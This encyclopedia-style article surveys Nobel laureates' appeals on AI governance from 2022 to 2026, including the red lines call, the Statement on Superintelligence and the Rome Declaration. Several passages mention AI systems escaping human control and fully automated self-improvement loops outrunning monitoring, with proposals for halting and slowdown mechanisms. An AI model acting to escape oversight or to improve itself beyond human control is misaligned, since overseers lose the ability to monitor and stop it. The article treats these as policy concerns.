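# Nobel laureates and other public figures in the debate over AI governance

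## What the Nobel Prize confers and how a public figure can affect policy

On 22 September 2025 the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, announced a public appeal on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United Nations General Assembly hall in New York. Its signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that an agreement would prohibit outright. She spoke at a one-hour meeting for the UN's eightieth anniversary. The official record, the United Nations' *High-level plenary meeting to commemorate the eightieth anniversary* (2025), lists "reflections by eminent speakers" between the Secretary-General's remarks and a poem. Ressa called cooperation "the only rational way to pursue national interests" in a statement that the campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, printed in *Former Heads of State, Nobel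 Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

Ressa's prize had nothing to do with AI. She co-founded Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, and had to post bail ten times to stay free under the Duterte government. She received the prize for her "efforts to safeguard freedom of expression", according to the Nobel citation reproduced in the profile *Maria Ressa* on the prize's website. She has since taken roles closer to AI, as vice-chair of a UN panel on internet governance and as the leader of projects on AI and democracy at Columbia University, but she is not a computer scientist.

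Since 2022, Nobel laureates, many of them peace laureates like Ressa, have signed or led a series of such appeals on the risks of AI and other digital technology. People disagree about whether laureates should do this and whether it makes any difference. Both disagreements depend partly on what an audience can infer about a person from the prize.

### Who awards the prizes

Alfred Nobel directed in his will of 1895 that the income from his fortune should go each year to those who had "conferred the greatest benefit to humankind". He named five fields and chose who would judge each. The Nobel Foundation, which manages the money, quotes the will in its statutes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards the prizes in physics and chemistry, the Karolinska Institutet awards physiology or medicine, and the Swedish Academy awards literature. A committee of five elected by the Norwegian parliament,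 the Storting, awards the peace prize. Sweden's central bank added a prize in economics in 1968, and *Who selects the Nobel Prize laureates?* explains that the Academy of Sciences chooses its winners. The official overview, *The Nobel Prize*, includes economics in its total, though purists do not count it as a real Nobel. Between 1901 and 2025, 1,026 people and organisations won, including 143 for peace and 99 for economics.

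A laureate receives a medal, a diploma and money. In 2026 the sum was 12 million Swedish kronor, about $1.2 million. It was the same whether the prize went to one person, a small group or an organisation, according to the Associated Press' *A list of this year's Nobel Prize winners* (2026). Under the statutes, the laureate is expected to give one lecture on the winning work. The prize brings no office, seat on an advisory body or mandate to speak for anyone.

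People cannot nominate themselves for a Nobel Prize. Qualified nominators propose candidates, and the judges may reward a work only if experience or expert scrutiny has shown its outstanding importance. No one can appeal the decision, and the files stay closed for at least fifty years. The public therefore learns only a name and a short citation, and has to take the judges' reasoning on trust. When a laureate joins a debate on another subject, their influence probably comes mostly from that trust.

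### The peace prize

Physicists scrutinize the work considered for the physics prize, but the members of the peace committee should reflect, as far as possible, the strength of the parties in the Storting. They serve six-year terms, according to the Nobel Peace Center's *The Norwegian Nobel Committee and Institute*. The first committee included both the prime minister and the foreign minister. Outsiders understandably doubted the committee's independence from the Norwegian state, so Norway barred serving ministers in 1936 and sitting members of parliament in 1977. Nobel never told anyone why he gave the task to Norwegians. One possible reason, according to *Norwegian Nobel Committee*, a history on the prize's website, is that the Storting had been the first national legislature to vote support for the international peace movement.

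Eligible nominators for the Peace Prize also come mostly from politics, law and the humanities. The *Special regulations for the award of the Nobel Peace Prize* list members of national assemblies and governments, judges of international courts, university rectors, past peace laureates, and professors of history, philosophy, law, theology and the social sciences. Professors of engineering or natural science are not on the list.

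Organisations can win too. The Foundation's statutes leave that choice to each awarding body, and the Norwegian committee has awarded prizes to organisations since 1904, the earliest entry in *Nobel Prize awarded organisations*. Just over a quarter of the 287 candidates for 2026 were organisations, according to *Nobel Peace Prize to be awarded in Norway* (Manenkov, Lewis and Dazio, 2026). When the winner is a person, character also matters. A committee member said in *Behind the scenes of the Nobel Peace Prize* that the contribution comes first, but the person and the contribution are "interwoven".

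The 2026 prize went to Navi Pillay, a South African judge who headed the international tribunal on the Rwandan genocide (AFP's *Navi Pillay, South African rights champion, wins Nobel Peace Prize* (2026) outlines her career). No one tests candidates like Pillay or Ressa on technical knowledge, and there is no reason to. The prize is evidence of what somebody did, often at personal sacrifice, rather than of what they know about software.

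### Computing and the prizes of 2024

Computer science has no Nobel Prize because Nobel picked the fields he was most involved in, and electronic computers did not exist in 1895. The Nobel Foundation has since refused to add categories. Ten scientists asked it in 2009 to consider some, with public health and the environment in mind, and its head, Michael Sohlman, told reporters, "There will not be any new prizes" (AFP, *'Narrow' Nobel Prize categories stir debate*, 2010). In the same article, the biochemist and laureate Tim Hunt credited the prize committees with "extreme ingenuity" in working around the narrow categories. Computer scientists have the Turing Award instead, which many people call the Nobel Prize of computing, as the University of Toronto (2024) noted when one of its professors, Geoffrey Hinton, won a Nobel Prize.

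Hinton shared the 2024 physics prize with John Hopfield for work that made machine learning with artificial neural networks possible. These are programs whose linked nodes adjust the strength of their connections as they train on data. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explained the award's connection to physics in terms of energy. Hopfield's network stores images as low-energy states. Given a distorted image, it updates its nodes one by one to lower the energy until it reaches the stored image most like the distorted one. Hinton built on this to make the Boltzmann machine, which learns from examples to recognise characteristic features in data.

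The Academy announced the chemistry prize a day later, giving half to David Baker for designing new proteins and half to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of the AI company Google DeepMind. Hassabis and Jumper's model, AlphaFold2, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, a problem that had been unsolved for fifty years. They have used it to predict the structures of nearly all the 200 million proteins known to researchers, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024).

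Some physicists were annoyed. Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* (2024) quoted the astrophysicist Jonathan Pritchard, who found it "hard to see that this is a physics discovery". It also gave the view of the theoretical physicist Matt Strassler, who replied in effect that the work belonged to physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience all at once. In Arise News' *Google's Nobel Prize Winners Spark Controversy Over AI Research*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the UN on AI, said the committee had been "very creative" in sending Hinton "through the physics route", but asked how else it could have rewarded the work.

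Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, won a Nobel long before the 2024 laureates. He received the economics prize in 1978 (Computational Complexity, *Computing and the Nobels*, 2024), though for a theory of how people decide with limited information and limited mental capacity. The science prizes have not gone to AI work every year since 2024. In 2026 they went to optogenetics, cosmic neutrinos and molecular chirality, which Shoba (2026), in *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries*, describes as work that had waited two to four decades for recognition.

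Still, since Hinton won his prize in 2024, the Nobel laureates who sign a statement about AI can include someone who helped invent the technology, as well as Ressa, who reports on the damage that technology does to public life.

### What a famous name brings to AI governance

AI governance is the body of rules and institutions that determine how people build and use AI, and who answers for it when something goes wrong. Companies make some of the rules themselves. A developer may promise to test each new system for dangerous abilities before release, but it can withdraw that promise. National law binds everyone within a country's borders and is backed by courts and fines. International agreements can cover a technology that crosses borders, but only among governments that choose to join and then keep their word. Much of what exists at the international level so far is meant for discussion.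 *The artificial intelligence we want*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, reports that member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in September 2024 and created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025. Neither body can forbid anything. Europe.Table's *Red lines for AI* (2025) reported that backers of the red lines Ressa announced want them to build on such frameworks and on companies' voluntary commitments, and to enforce them.

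A well-known person can bring several different things to a policy debate, and arguments about laureates often go wrong by treating them as one. Reach is how many people, and which people, hear a message. A laureate who speaks in the UN General Assembly hall reaches foreign ministers who don't read computer science journals. Credibility is how far an audience believes that a speaker is both competent on the matter and honest about it. Listeners may readily accept that an AI company's chief scientist is competent but still doubt the scientist's honesty, because the company sells the product.

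Moral authority is standing to be heard on what ought to be done, and people earn it by their conduct. Ressa has it on the duties of those who control information, because she kept publishing despite repeated arrests by the state. Epistemic authority is standing to be believed on a question of fact because one is likely to be right about it. Hinton has it on how a neural network learns from examples. Neither kind fully covers a question such as whether the state should license large AI systems, because the answer depends on judgements about law, cost and fairness as well as facts about the technology.

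A list of signatories doesn't show what reservations each person had. In *AI red lines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Ressa a personal hero and signed the call, but he could not fully endorse its use of the word "soon" and differed on what current AI models are doing.

The messenger effect is the change in an audience's response when the same message comes from a different speaker. A researcher could measure it by showing two random groups the same paragraph on AI, signed by a laureate for one group and by an unknown student for the other, and comparing how many people in each group agree. Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people and governments attend to, rather than what they conclude. An appeal that leads a parliament to hold its first hearing on AI has set the agenda, even if the parliament then votes down every AI bill.

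A public appeal can seem to have set an agenda when it did not. Ressa's announcement cannot have led to the Global Dialogue, because the UN General Assembly had created the Dialogue a month earlier. The dates alone could suggest otherwise, since the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, addressed a meeting to launch the Dialogue three days after Ressa spoke (United Nations, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, 2025). AI was already among the subjects for that week's meetings, as Chan (2025) reported in *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly*.

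### From coverage to decision

For a famous name to change policy by way of the public, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Coverage: journalists report the appeal.
2. Public attention: people notice the reports and give the subject some thought.
3. Changed belief: some of them come to think something that they did not think before.
4. Political priority: politicians see enough concern to move the matter up their own list.
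5. Decision: somebody with the power to act does so, whether a parliament, a minister, a company's board or a group of states.

In a hypothetical case, a peace laureate who won for clearing landmines publishes an appeal to her own parliament. She wants an outside safety test before any company releases a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of the day).

A deminer who wins a Nobel Prize and calls for a law requiring tests of AI systems could fail to change policy for several reasons. If the government falls the same morning, newspapers may have no room for her. If they put her on the front page, readers may recognise her and vaguely approve without reading the article. Those who do read it may not change their minds, since half already wanted the tests and the other half doubt that a deminer knows about software. Even if she wins over the doubters and a poll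 finds 70% in favour, the same people may rank the issue well below rents and hospital queues. Party leaders may then leave it alone, because no candidate expects to lose a seat over it. If the prime minister does adopt the bill, a coalition partner with data centres in its home region may vote for it only if companies can choose their own testers, and the law would then change very little.

International negotiations can end in much the same way. In *An information Armageddon* (2025), the Malaysian columnist Marina Mahathir, who once helped negotiate a UN declaration, describes opponents who would give up an odious paragraph only in exchange for a passage on human rights. She writes that the decisions made in the hall where Ressa spoke are often only symbolic.

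An appeal leads to a decision only if every link holds. If each of the five links had an even chance and the chances were independent, that would happen about once in 32 attempts, or 3% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, and the links are surely not independent, because a story big enough to fill the front pages also makes politicians more likely to act. But since every link must still hold, a burst of headlines is weak evidence that any law will change.

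A laureate can also appeal to policymakers directly, without first winning over the public, by talking to a minister in private or, as Ressa did, to a hall full of national delegations. Polls and press cuttings would not show the effect.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what laureates should do. Some say they should speak out, because their fame and moral standing can draw attention to dangers that concern everyone and that governments would otherwise put off addressing. Others say that a prize in one field is no reason to believe its holder on another, and that the public should listen to people with relevant evidence and skills. Still others object that attention is scarce and that famous signatories take it away from lesser-known people, including those AI systems already harm.

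## Appeals on AI signed by Nobel laureates, 2022 to 2026

Between September 2022 and December 2026, Nobel laureates signed at least nine public appeals about AI or about the online platforms that use it. Two organisations come up repeatedly. Nelson Mandela founded The Elders, a group of former presidents, prime ministers and other public figures, in 2007. Its chair, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, won the 2016 Peace Prize. The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies.

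| Date | Appeal | Signatories | Addressee | Main demand | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Ressa and Muratov's ten-point plan | 11 laureates; over 90 other people and organisations | The EU, the UN, rights-respecting governments | End the business model of profiting from surveillance; rebuild independent journalism | None |
| 14 February 2024 | Letter of The Elders and the Future of Life Institute | 2,672 signatures in all | World leaders | Act on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI | None |
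| 22 September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | 10 laureates among over 200 people; 70 organisations | Governments | An enforced international agreement on prohibited uses and behaviours | End of 2026 |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Geoffrey Hinton and others; 134,015 signatures in all | Nobody named | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | None; the prohibition would last until two conditions hold |
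| 27 March 2026 | The Elders' call | 2 laureates among 16 people | Governments | Manage AI urgently; hold a more inclusive global dialogue | None |
| 13 July 2026 | "We Must Act Now" | 16 laureates among over 200 economists and AI researchers | Economists, policymakers, technology leaders | Study AI's economic effects; start building policies and institutions | None |
| 16 July 2026 | Rome Declaration | Over a dozen laureates at the signing; over 200 people at the assembly | Governments, AI developers, researchers, international bodies | A treaty on AI in nuclear systems; limits on automated self-improvement; the means for a coordinated slowdown | None for AI |
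| 4 December 2026 | Declaration of the 20th World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates | Over 20 peace laureates at the summit | Governments | A binding treaty on AI; a ban on autonomous weapons | An immediate freeze, in one press summary |
| 8 December 2026 | Open letter to AI lab staff | Dmitry Muratov, Stuart Russell and over 40 disarmament leaders | Engineers and researchers at frontier AI labs | "Draw a line" | Before staff lose their leverage |

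Several laureates signed more than one appeal, so adding up the laureates in the table would overstate how many have signed. Maria Ressa signed the first plan, the red lines call and The Elders' call. Santos signed the red lines call, The Elders' call and the Rome Declaration. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 economics prize, signed the red lines call and "We Must Act Now". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has no Nobel Prize, signed at least four of the nine appeals.

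Over these four years, the appeals' main subject moved from the damage that platforms do to public debate towards weapons and the loss of human control over AI. The demands also grew stronger, from asking leaders to pay attention to asking them for treaties. This change was not steady, since two of the 2026 appeals, The Elders' call and "We Must Act Now", ask for no prohibition.

### From social media to AI, 2022 to 2024

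The first appeal was mostly about social media. Ressa and the Russian newspaper editor Dmitry Muratov, her co-winner in 2021, wanted governments to stop technology companies from making money by tracking users. They also wanted to end discrimination by technology and rebuild independent journalism. Ressa presented the plan at a conference in Oslo, according to the Nobel Peace Center's *Nobel Laureates launched action plan to support journalism and fight disinformation*. Muratov spoke by video because Mikhail Gorbachev's death had kept him from travelling. The appeal is relevant to AI because platforms use machine learning to choose which posts people see, and Ressa accused the companies of a business model that promotes "lies, anger and hate" for profit.

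The two laureates had relevant experience on this subject as well as fame, since they had won the prize for journalism under hostile governments. Many of the peace laureates who signed later appeals had won for work less closely related to the subject.

OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the Oslo conference, and from then on the best-known appeals were about AI itself. In March 2023, 1,100 technologists and AI researchers, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems (Fortune, 2023). In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed it before winning their Nobel Prizes.

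The Elders joined these appeals on 14 February 2024 with a letter to world leaders, written with the Future of Life Institute. The letter, headed "long-view leadership on existential threats", warned of the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and "ungoverned AI". According to the summary that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Open Letter Against Reckless Nuclear Escalation and Use*, the signatories wanted decision-makers to "urgently address" all four. Ungoverned AI is a very different subject from the ranking of posts on Facebook, but the letter still expressed a general concern.

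### Two calls for prohibition in 2025

Nineteen months later, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Ressa announced at the UN, gave governments a deadline of the end of 2026. It cited earlier international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents.

The organisers left the choice of red lines to governments. They proposed no specific legal framework but suggested candidates such as a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, as The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN* reported. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Leaving the choice open probably made it easier for people with different worries to sign. In her statement for the launch, Ressa put "epistemic chaos" first, meaning a breakdown in people's ability to agree on what is true, and engineered pandemics second. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner,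 worried instead about a race towards ever more capable and autonomous systems.

The laureates who signed also came from fields other than Ressa's, and included the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Acemoglu as well as Hinton. Several signatories worked for the companies that the agreement would restrain, among them the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Another signatory, Ahmet Üzümcü, used to direct the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which won the 2013 Peace Prize, but he is not a laureate because the prize belongs to the organisation. The same distinction applies to the disarmament groups behind the later appeals.

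A month later the Future of Life Institute took roughly the opposite approach, naming exactly what it wanted prohibited but not who should prohibit it or by when. It called for a halt to the development of superintelligence, which Fortune (2025) described as a hypothetical technology that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity. The institute wanted development to stop until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Its website dates the statement 22 September 2025, the day of the red lines launch, but Fortune covered it as new on 22 October, which is very likely the right date.

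People disagreed at once about how much this asked for. Fortune called it a ban. Russell, who signed, wrote in a comment printed by CBS News that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition better than the second, which would keep the prohibition in place until the public wanted a superintelligent system built, even if every expert agreed that it was safe. The second condition concerns democratic consent, a question on which computer scientists have no more authority than anyone else.

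The signatories were a stranger mix than before. They included Bengio and Hinton, the businessman Richard Branson, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck.

### The Elders' call and the Pope's encyclical

*Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, published by The Elders in March 2026, goes no further than the previous appeal and proposes no treaty, prohibition or deadline. It rebuts three excuses for inaction: that the technology moves too fast to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, and that competition between countries matters more than public safety. It then lists the problems the signatories find most urgent. Armed forces are putting commercial AI into weapons prematurely. Governments and companies are using AI for mass surveillance and discrimination, and political disinformation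 is undermining trust. Data centres use more electricity than some whole countries and deplete water where it is scarce.

The signatories do not mention superintelligence or AI escaping human control, although two of them, Bengio and Russell, had signed the Statement on Superintelligence five months earlier. This is probably because of the other signatories, including Kate Crawford, Alondra Nelson and Lucy Suchman, who study AI's effects on society. All sixteen signatories asked for a broader idea of "AI safety" that includes social, political and economic effects. Santos and Ressa were the only laureates among them. Disinformation, the subject of the 2022 plan, was again one of the main concerns.

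On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter on Catholic teaching) about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Leo wants a global effort to regulate AI so that it respects human dignity and promotes a just peace. According to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026), he also urges civil society, AI builders and governments not to leave the main decisions to a technological elite. He describes the choice as one between raising a new Tower of Babel and building "the city where God and humanity dwell together", which El Pregonero's *Una humanidad que hay que salvar* (2026) quotes in Spanish.

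The Pope is not a laureate, and as a religious leader he has moral rather than technical standing on AI. But unlike most campaigners, he had a place to bring people together and a text they could rally around. Two months after the encyclical, the Vatican hosted an assembly of laureates that its organisers explicitly presented as following from the letter, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026).

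### The Rome Declaration

The assembly met from 14 to 16 July 2026, spending the first two days on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome, and the last at Rome's City Hall, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026). The Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) attributes the initiative to two anti-nuclear bodies: International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors' groups that won the 1985 Peace Prize, and the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which had gathered laureates and nuclear experts in Chicago a year earlier and produced 14 recommendations to world leaders.

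The Chicago meeting is a useful baseline for the one in Rome, since some of the same people organised both. In 2025 the laureates asked states for "increased cooperative dialogue" on the scientific, legal and military implications of AI, and in 2026 they asked for a treaty. Clarke also reports a much wider group in Rome, with laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics, religious leaders from several faiths, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Brian Schmidt, who shared the 2011 physics prize, thought bringing these groups together had "clarified the risk".

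The number of laureates who backed the Rome Declaration depends on who is counted. Taboada and Torres Fonseca (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, report that more than 30 laureates attended the gathering. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) gives 30, but includes organisations that hold the prize. Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, reports that over a dozen laureates signed at the ceremony on 16 July. Santos and Denis Mukwege, the Congolese surgeon who shared the 2018 Peace Prize, both signed. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons* has since opened the text to signature by the public, so the total number of signatures will become a less reliable guide to how many laureates support it.

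#### How the participants wrote it

Participants worked on the draft in closed meetings as well as public panels. The political scientist Toni Erskine belonged to a working group on global institutions, AI regulation and the prospects for talks between the United States, Russia and China, according to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly*. Clarke quotes a sentence from the organisers' preparatory materials about "embarking on an equally dangerous AI race", and the same sentence appears in the final preamble. The organisers therefore probably brought at least part of a draft, which the groups then revised.

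Two versions of the appeal are in circulation, and they differ slightly, mostly in the passages on nuclear policy. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls on nuclear states to "progressively reduce the likelihood of first use" of their weapons and strengthen strategic stability. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) omits the words "progressively" and "strategic stability". The differences do not affect the demands on AI.

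#### The demands on AI developers

The declaration has six principles. The second, on responsible development, contains most of the demands on companies. It calls for developers to publish the principles that guide how their models behave, and to be liable if the models do not follow them. This would let courts hold companies to documents that are now voluntary.

The second principle also deals with recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI system does the research that produces a better AI system, which then does the next round of research. If each round is faster than the last, people may soon be unable to follow what is happening. The participants want no organisation to start, and no government to permit, a "fully-automated" loop of this kind without the means to monitor the systems and halt them if necessary.

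The prohibition is narrower than it may appear. A laboratory whose staff approve each new design would arguably not be running a fully automated loop, and one without this approval could still go ahead if it had good monitoring and a working off switch. The participants did not specify who would judge whether the monitoring was good enough, and that judgement would be most of the difficulty with a system that improves quickly. Still, none of the laureates' earlier appeals had singled out a particular step in AI research and attached a condition to it.

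In the fourth principle, on governance, the participants asked governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" by setting up shared mechanisms, such as verification and evaluations by both the developers and outsiders. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and they left open when a slowdown should happen. They also endorsed the UN's scientific panel on AI and called for more research into new institutions for governing AI internationally.

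Staff at the AI companies asked for something very similar less than two weeks later. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees warned that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They argued that the mechanism has to be shared because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress. Clarke puts the number of signatories at more than 1,300, so the list apparently grew. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them.

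More than a thousand people who build AI systems wanted much the same preparations for a slowdown as the laureates, peace campaigners and clergy at the Rome assembly. This suggests that engineers take at least that part of the laureates' appeal seriously. The two groups may not have reached that view independently, since lab experts also attended the assembly.

#### Nuclear weapons and the remaining principles

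The third principle is that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and that states should adopt a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. Because the treaty would cover only "reckless" integration, a state could presumably still use AI to sort data from early-warning satellites, as long as people kept "meaningful human control". The participants also want nuclear states to review their forces for weaknesses that would let AI-assisted attackers manipulate them.

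Autonomous weapons in general are absent. CADE lists them among the subjects of the declaration, but neither published version mentions them.

The first principle presents AI as an arena of strategic competition, like nuclear weapons before it, and recommends sharing its benefits and holding back from its most destabilising uses. The fifth covers education and young leaders, and proposes a "digital commons" of data on nuclear weapons, ungoverned AI and other existential threats. The sixth has little to do with AI and lists long-standing disarmament goals: negotiations towards the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed time frame, lower alert levels, more time for leaders to decide, and an end to plans for launching on warning of an attack. These demands are detailed because the peace laureates and their organisations knew the subject well.

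The preamble still includes the concerns of 2022, stating that "without facts there can be no truth" and without truth no trust. Ressa used almost the same words in her 2021 Nobel lecture. She and Muratov saw the corruption of facts as a threat to democracy, whereas the Rome participants listed it among the ways AI could make war more likely, because rivals who share no facts cannot verify each other's promises.

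### "We Must Act Now"

Three days before the Rome signing, another group of laureates published a four-sentence text with a different view of what was urgent. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced sixteen laureates among more than 200 signatories. The laureates included Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 economics prize, and Acemoglu.

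These signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the effects more deeply and to start building policies and institutions so that AI complements human abilities and benefits society. Korinek says this is urgent because societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, while AI "may give us only a few years".

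Both groups therefore expect rapid change. What they want done about it is quite different:

- **The pace of AI.** The Rome participants want the ability to slow frontier development down. The economists want to be ready when its effects arrive, and to steer it towards helping workers.
- **Who has to act.** The Rome participants address states and companies above all. The economists include their own profession, which they think knows too little.
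- **Firmness.** The Rome participants ask for a treaty, legal liability and a conditional prohibition. The economists ask for research and for a start on institutions that they do not yet specify.
- **Jobs.** For the economists, the effect on workers is a central question. The Rome preamble predicts "mass job loss", but largely as something that would sharpen competition between nuclear-armed states.

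The economists' statement probably attracted sixteen laureates partly because it is short. Economists who disagree about taxes, wages and the speed of automation can all sign a request for more research. Six principles give a potential signatory more to dislike.

The economists also come closest to signing within their own expertise. A Nobel Prize in economics is real, if imperfect, evidence that its holder can judge how a new technology might affect wages and output. It is weaker evidence that the holder can judge how soon the technology will arrive, which the warning also depends on. The organisers had other help with timing, since Korinek was on leave at Anthropic and Cunningham is a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

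### December 2026

Peace laureates returned to Rome for the 20th in a series of summits that Gorbachev helped to begin. The summit, titled "AI Journey for Peace", ran from 2 to 4 December, according to the World Summit of Nobel Laureates for Peace's *Speakers* (2026). Economists, philosophers, policymakers and AI pioneers also attended. On the first day the Pope received the participants at the Vatican and gave an address, which the Holy See published as *Partecipanti al Summit dei Premi Nobel per la Pace* (Leo XIV, 2026).

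Ira Helfand of IPPNW, which had helped to start the July assembly, read the final declaration on stage. The Italian press gave differing accounts of its contents. A Vatican News summary in Zazoom's *Summit Nobel per la Pace appello finale* (2026) lists a binding international treaty to regulate AI, a ban on autonomous weapons and action against the risk of nuclear escalation. A line from the news agency ANSA in Zazoom's *L'AI non regolamentata è una minaccia per l'umanità* (2026) adds an immediate freeze on unregulated AI and says the treaty should be a UN one on the model of CERN. Member states jointly fund and govern CERN, a European physics laboratory, so the laureates may have had a shared research institution in mind. According to a third summary, in Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale l'allarme dei Nobel per la Pace* (2026), the laureates asked for a suspension of the most advanced systems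 until their safety is guaranteed, and for a ban on military use.

These demands would have different effects. A government could end a freeze on "unregulated" AI by passing regulations, whereas a suspension until safety is guaranteed might last for decades. A ban on all military use would stop armies from using AI even for logistics or translation, which a ban on autonomous weapons would allow. All the accounts include a call for binding international rules, and each goes beyond the July declaration in at least one respect. The participants in Rome that summer had asked for a treaty covering only AI in nuclear systems, and for the means to slow AI development rather than a halt.

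Four days after the summit closed, Helfand and the British scientist Philip Webber published an open letter in the American magazine The Nation, addressed to engineers and researchers at frontier AI labs. Muratov, Russell and more than 40 disarmament leaders signed it. The Nation's *Philip Webber* (2026), the magazine's author page, summarizes the letter as urging the lab employees to "draw a line before their leverage disappears". That leverage presumably comes from the companies' need for human researchers, and would shrink as AI takes over the research.

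This appeal is the first in the table addressed to individual employees, who can refuse work without waiting for a parliament or a treaty conference. The earlier appeals that name an addressee went to leaders, institutions or whole professions. The signatories came from Pugwash, IPPNW, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and the International Peace Bureau, all of which have won the Peace Prize as organisations. Muratov is the only individual laureate named in the magazine's summary. The picture above the letter shows Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project for reasons of conscience and later won the prize, so the editors evidently saw a precedent.

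### Organisers and recruitment

Someone other than an individual laureate started most of the appeals. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ran the red lines call, and the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence. None of the four organisers of "We Must Act Now" has a Nobel Prize. IPPNW has one as an organisation, and its members have played a central role in the three most recent disarmament texts. Two individual laureates, Ressa and Muratov, did lead the 2022 plan, and a third, Santos, chairs The Elders, whose work on AI the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports.

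The laureates' signatures show that they were willing to endorse a text, but rarely show who chose the subject or wrote the words. A signatory's expertise may therefore not match the expertise behind the text. A peace laureate with no technical training may have signed a demand that AI researchers worked out carefully, and a physics laureate may have endorsed a disarmament programme that anti-nuclear groups have promoted for decades.

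Organisers seldom explain publicly how they chose whom to ask. The Future of Life Institute is a partial exception. CBS News reported that it sought out Bannon and Beck to appeal to President Trump's political movement, which suggests it chose messengers for particular audiences. The red lines campaign advertised the range of its signatories as a sign that concern had spread beyond AI scientists to economics, human rights and diplomacy. In Rome, Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies ethics and medicine, told Taboada and Torres Fonseca that the declaration was "particularly important because it has been signed by Nobel Laureates".

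## The case for laureates speaking out

The organisers of the Rome assembly had AI researchers, diplomats and nuclear experts present and could have published a warning under those names alone, but they wanted laureates too. One reason seems to be that they think leaders lack the will to act more than they lack information. The laureates and experts who met in Chicago in 2025 took that view of nuclear weapons. *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) blames a "lack of political will" and asks scientists, civil society and "communities of faith" to put pressure on leaders. Alexandra Bell, who heads the Bulletin and helped organise the Chicago meeting, defended this approach in Truthout's *Scientists say public engagement and pressure are key to reducing nuclear risks*, saying that major reductions in nuclear threats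 have followed years or decades of grassroots effort.

The advocates give different reasons for speaking out. Maria Ressa argues from damage she has seen. In her 2021 Nobel lecture, she compared the harm done to public information online with the explosion of an invisible atom bomb, and asked for new institutions like those that states built after 1945. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, draws on that campaign's success. Her Nobel lecture described the partnership between campaigners and smaller states as "a new kind of 'superpower'". In Rome, she sat on a panel about the moral challenges of AI and war, according to ANU.

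Juan Manuel Santos, who negotiated an end to Colombia's war with the FARC guerrillas, said when he accepted his prize that it was much harder to make peace than to wage war. In Rome he signed a call, published by the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, to reduce the risks of AI "while the choice remains ours". Brian Schmidt, an astronomer, called the subject "a very complicated new space" in Clarke's report. That complexity is a better reason to hold meetings than to make any particular demand.

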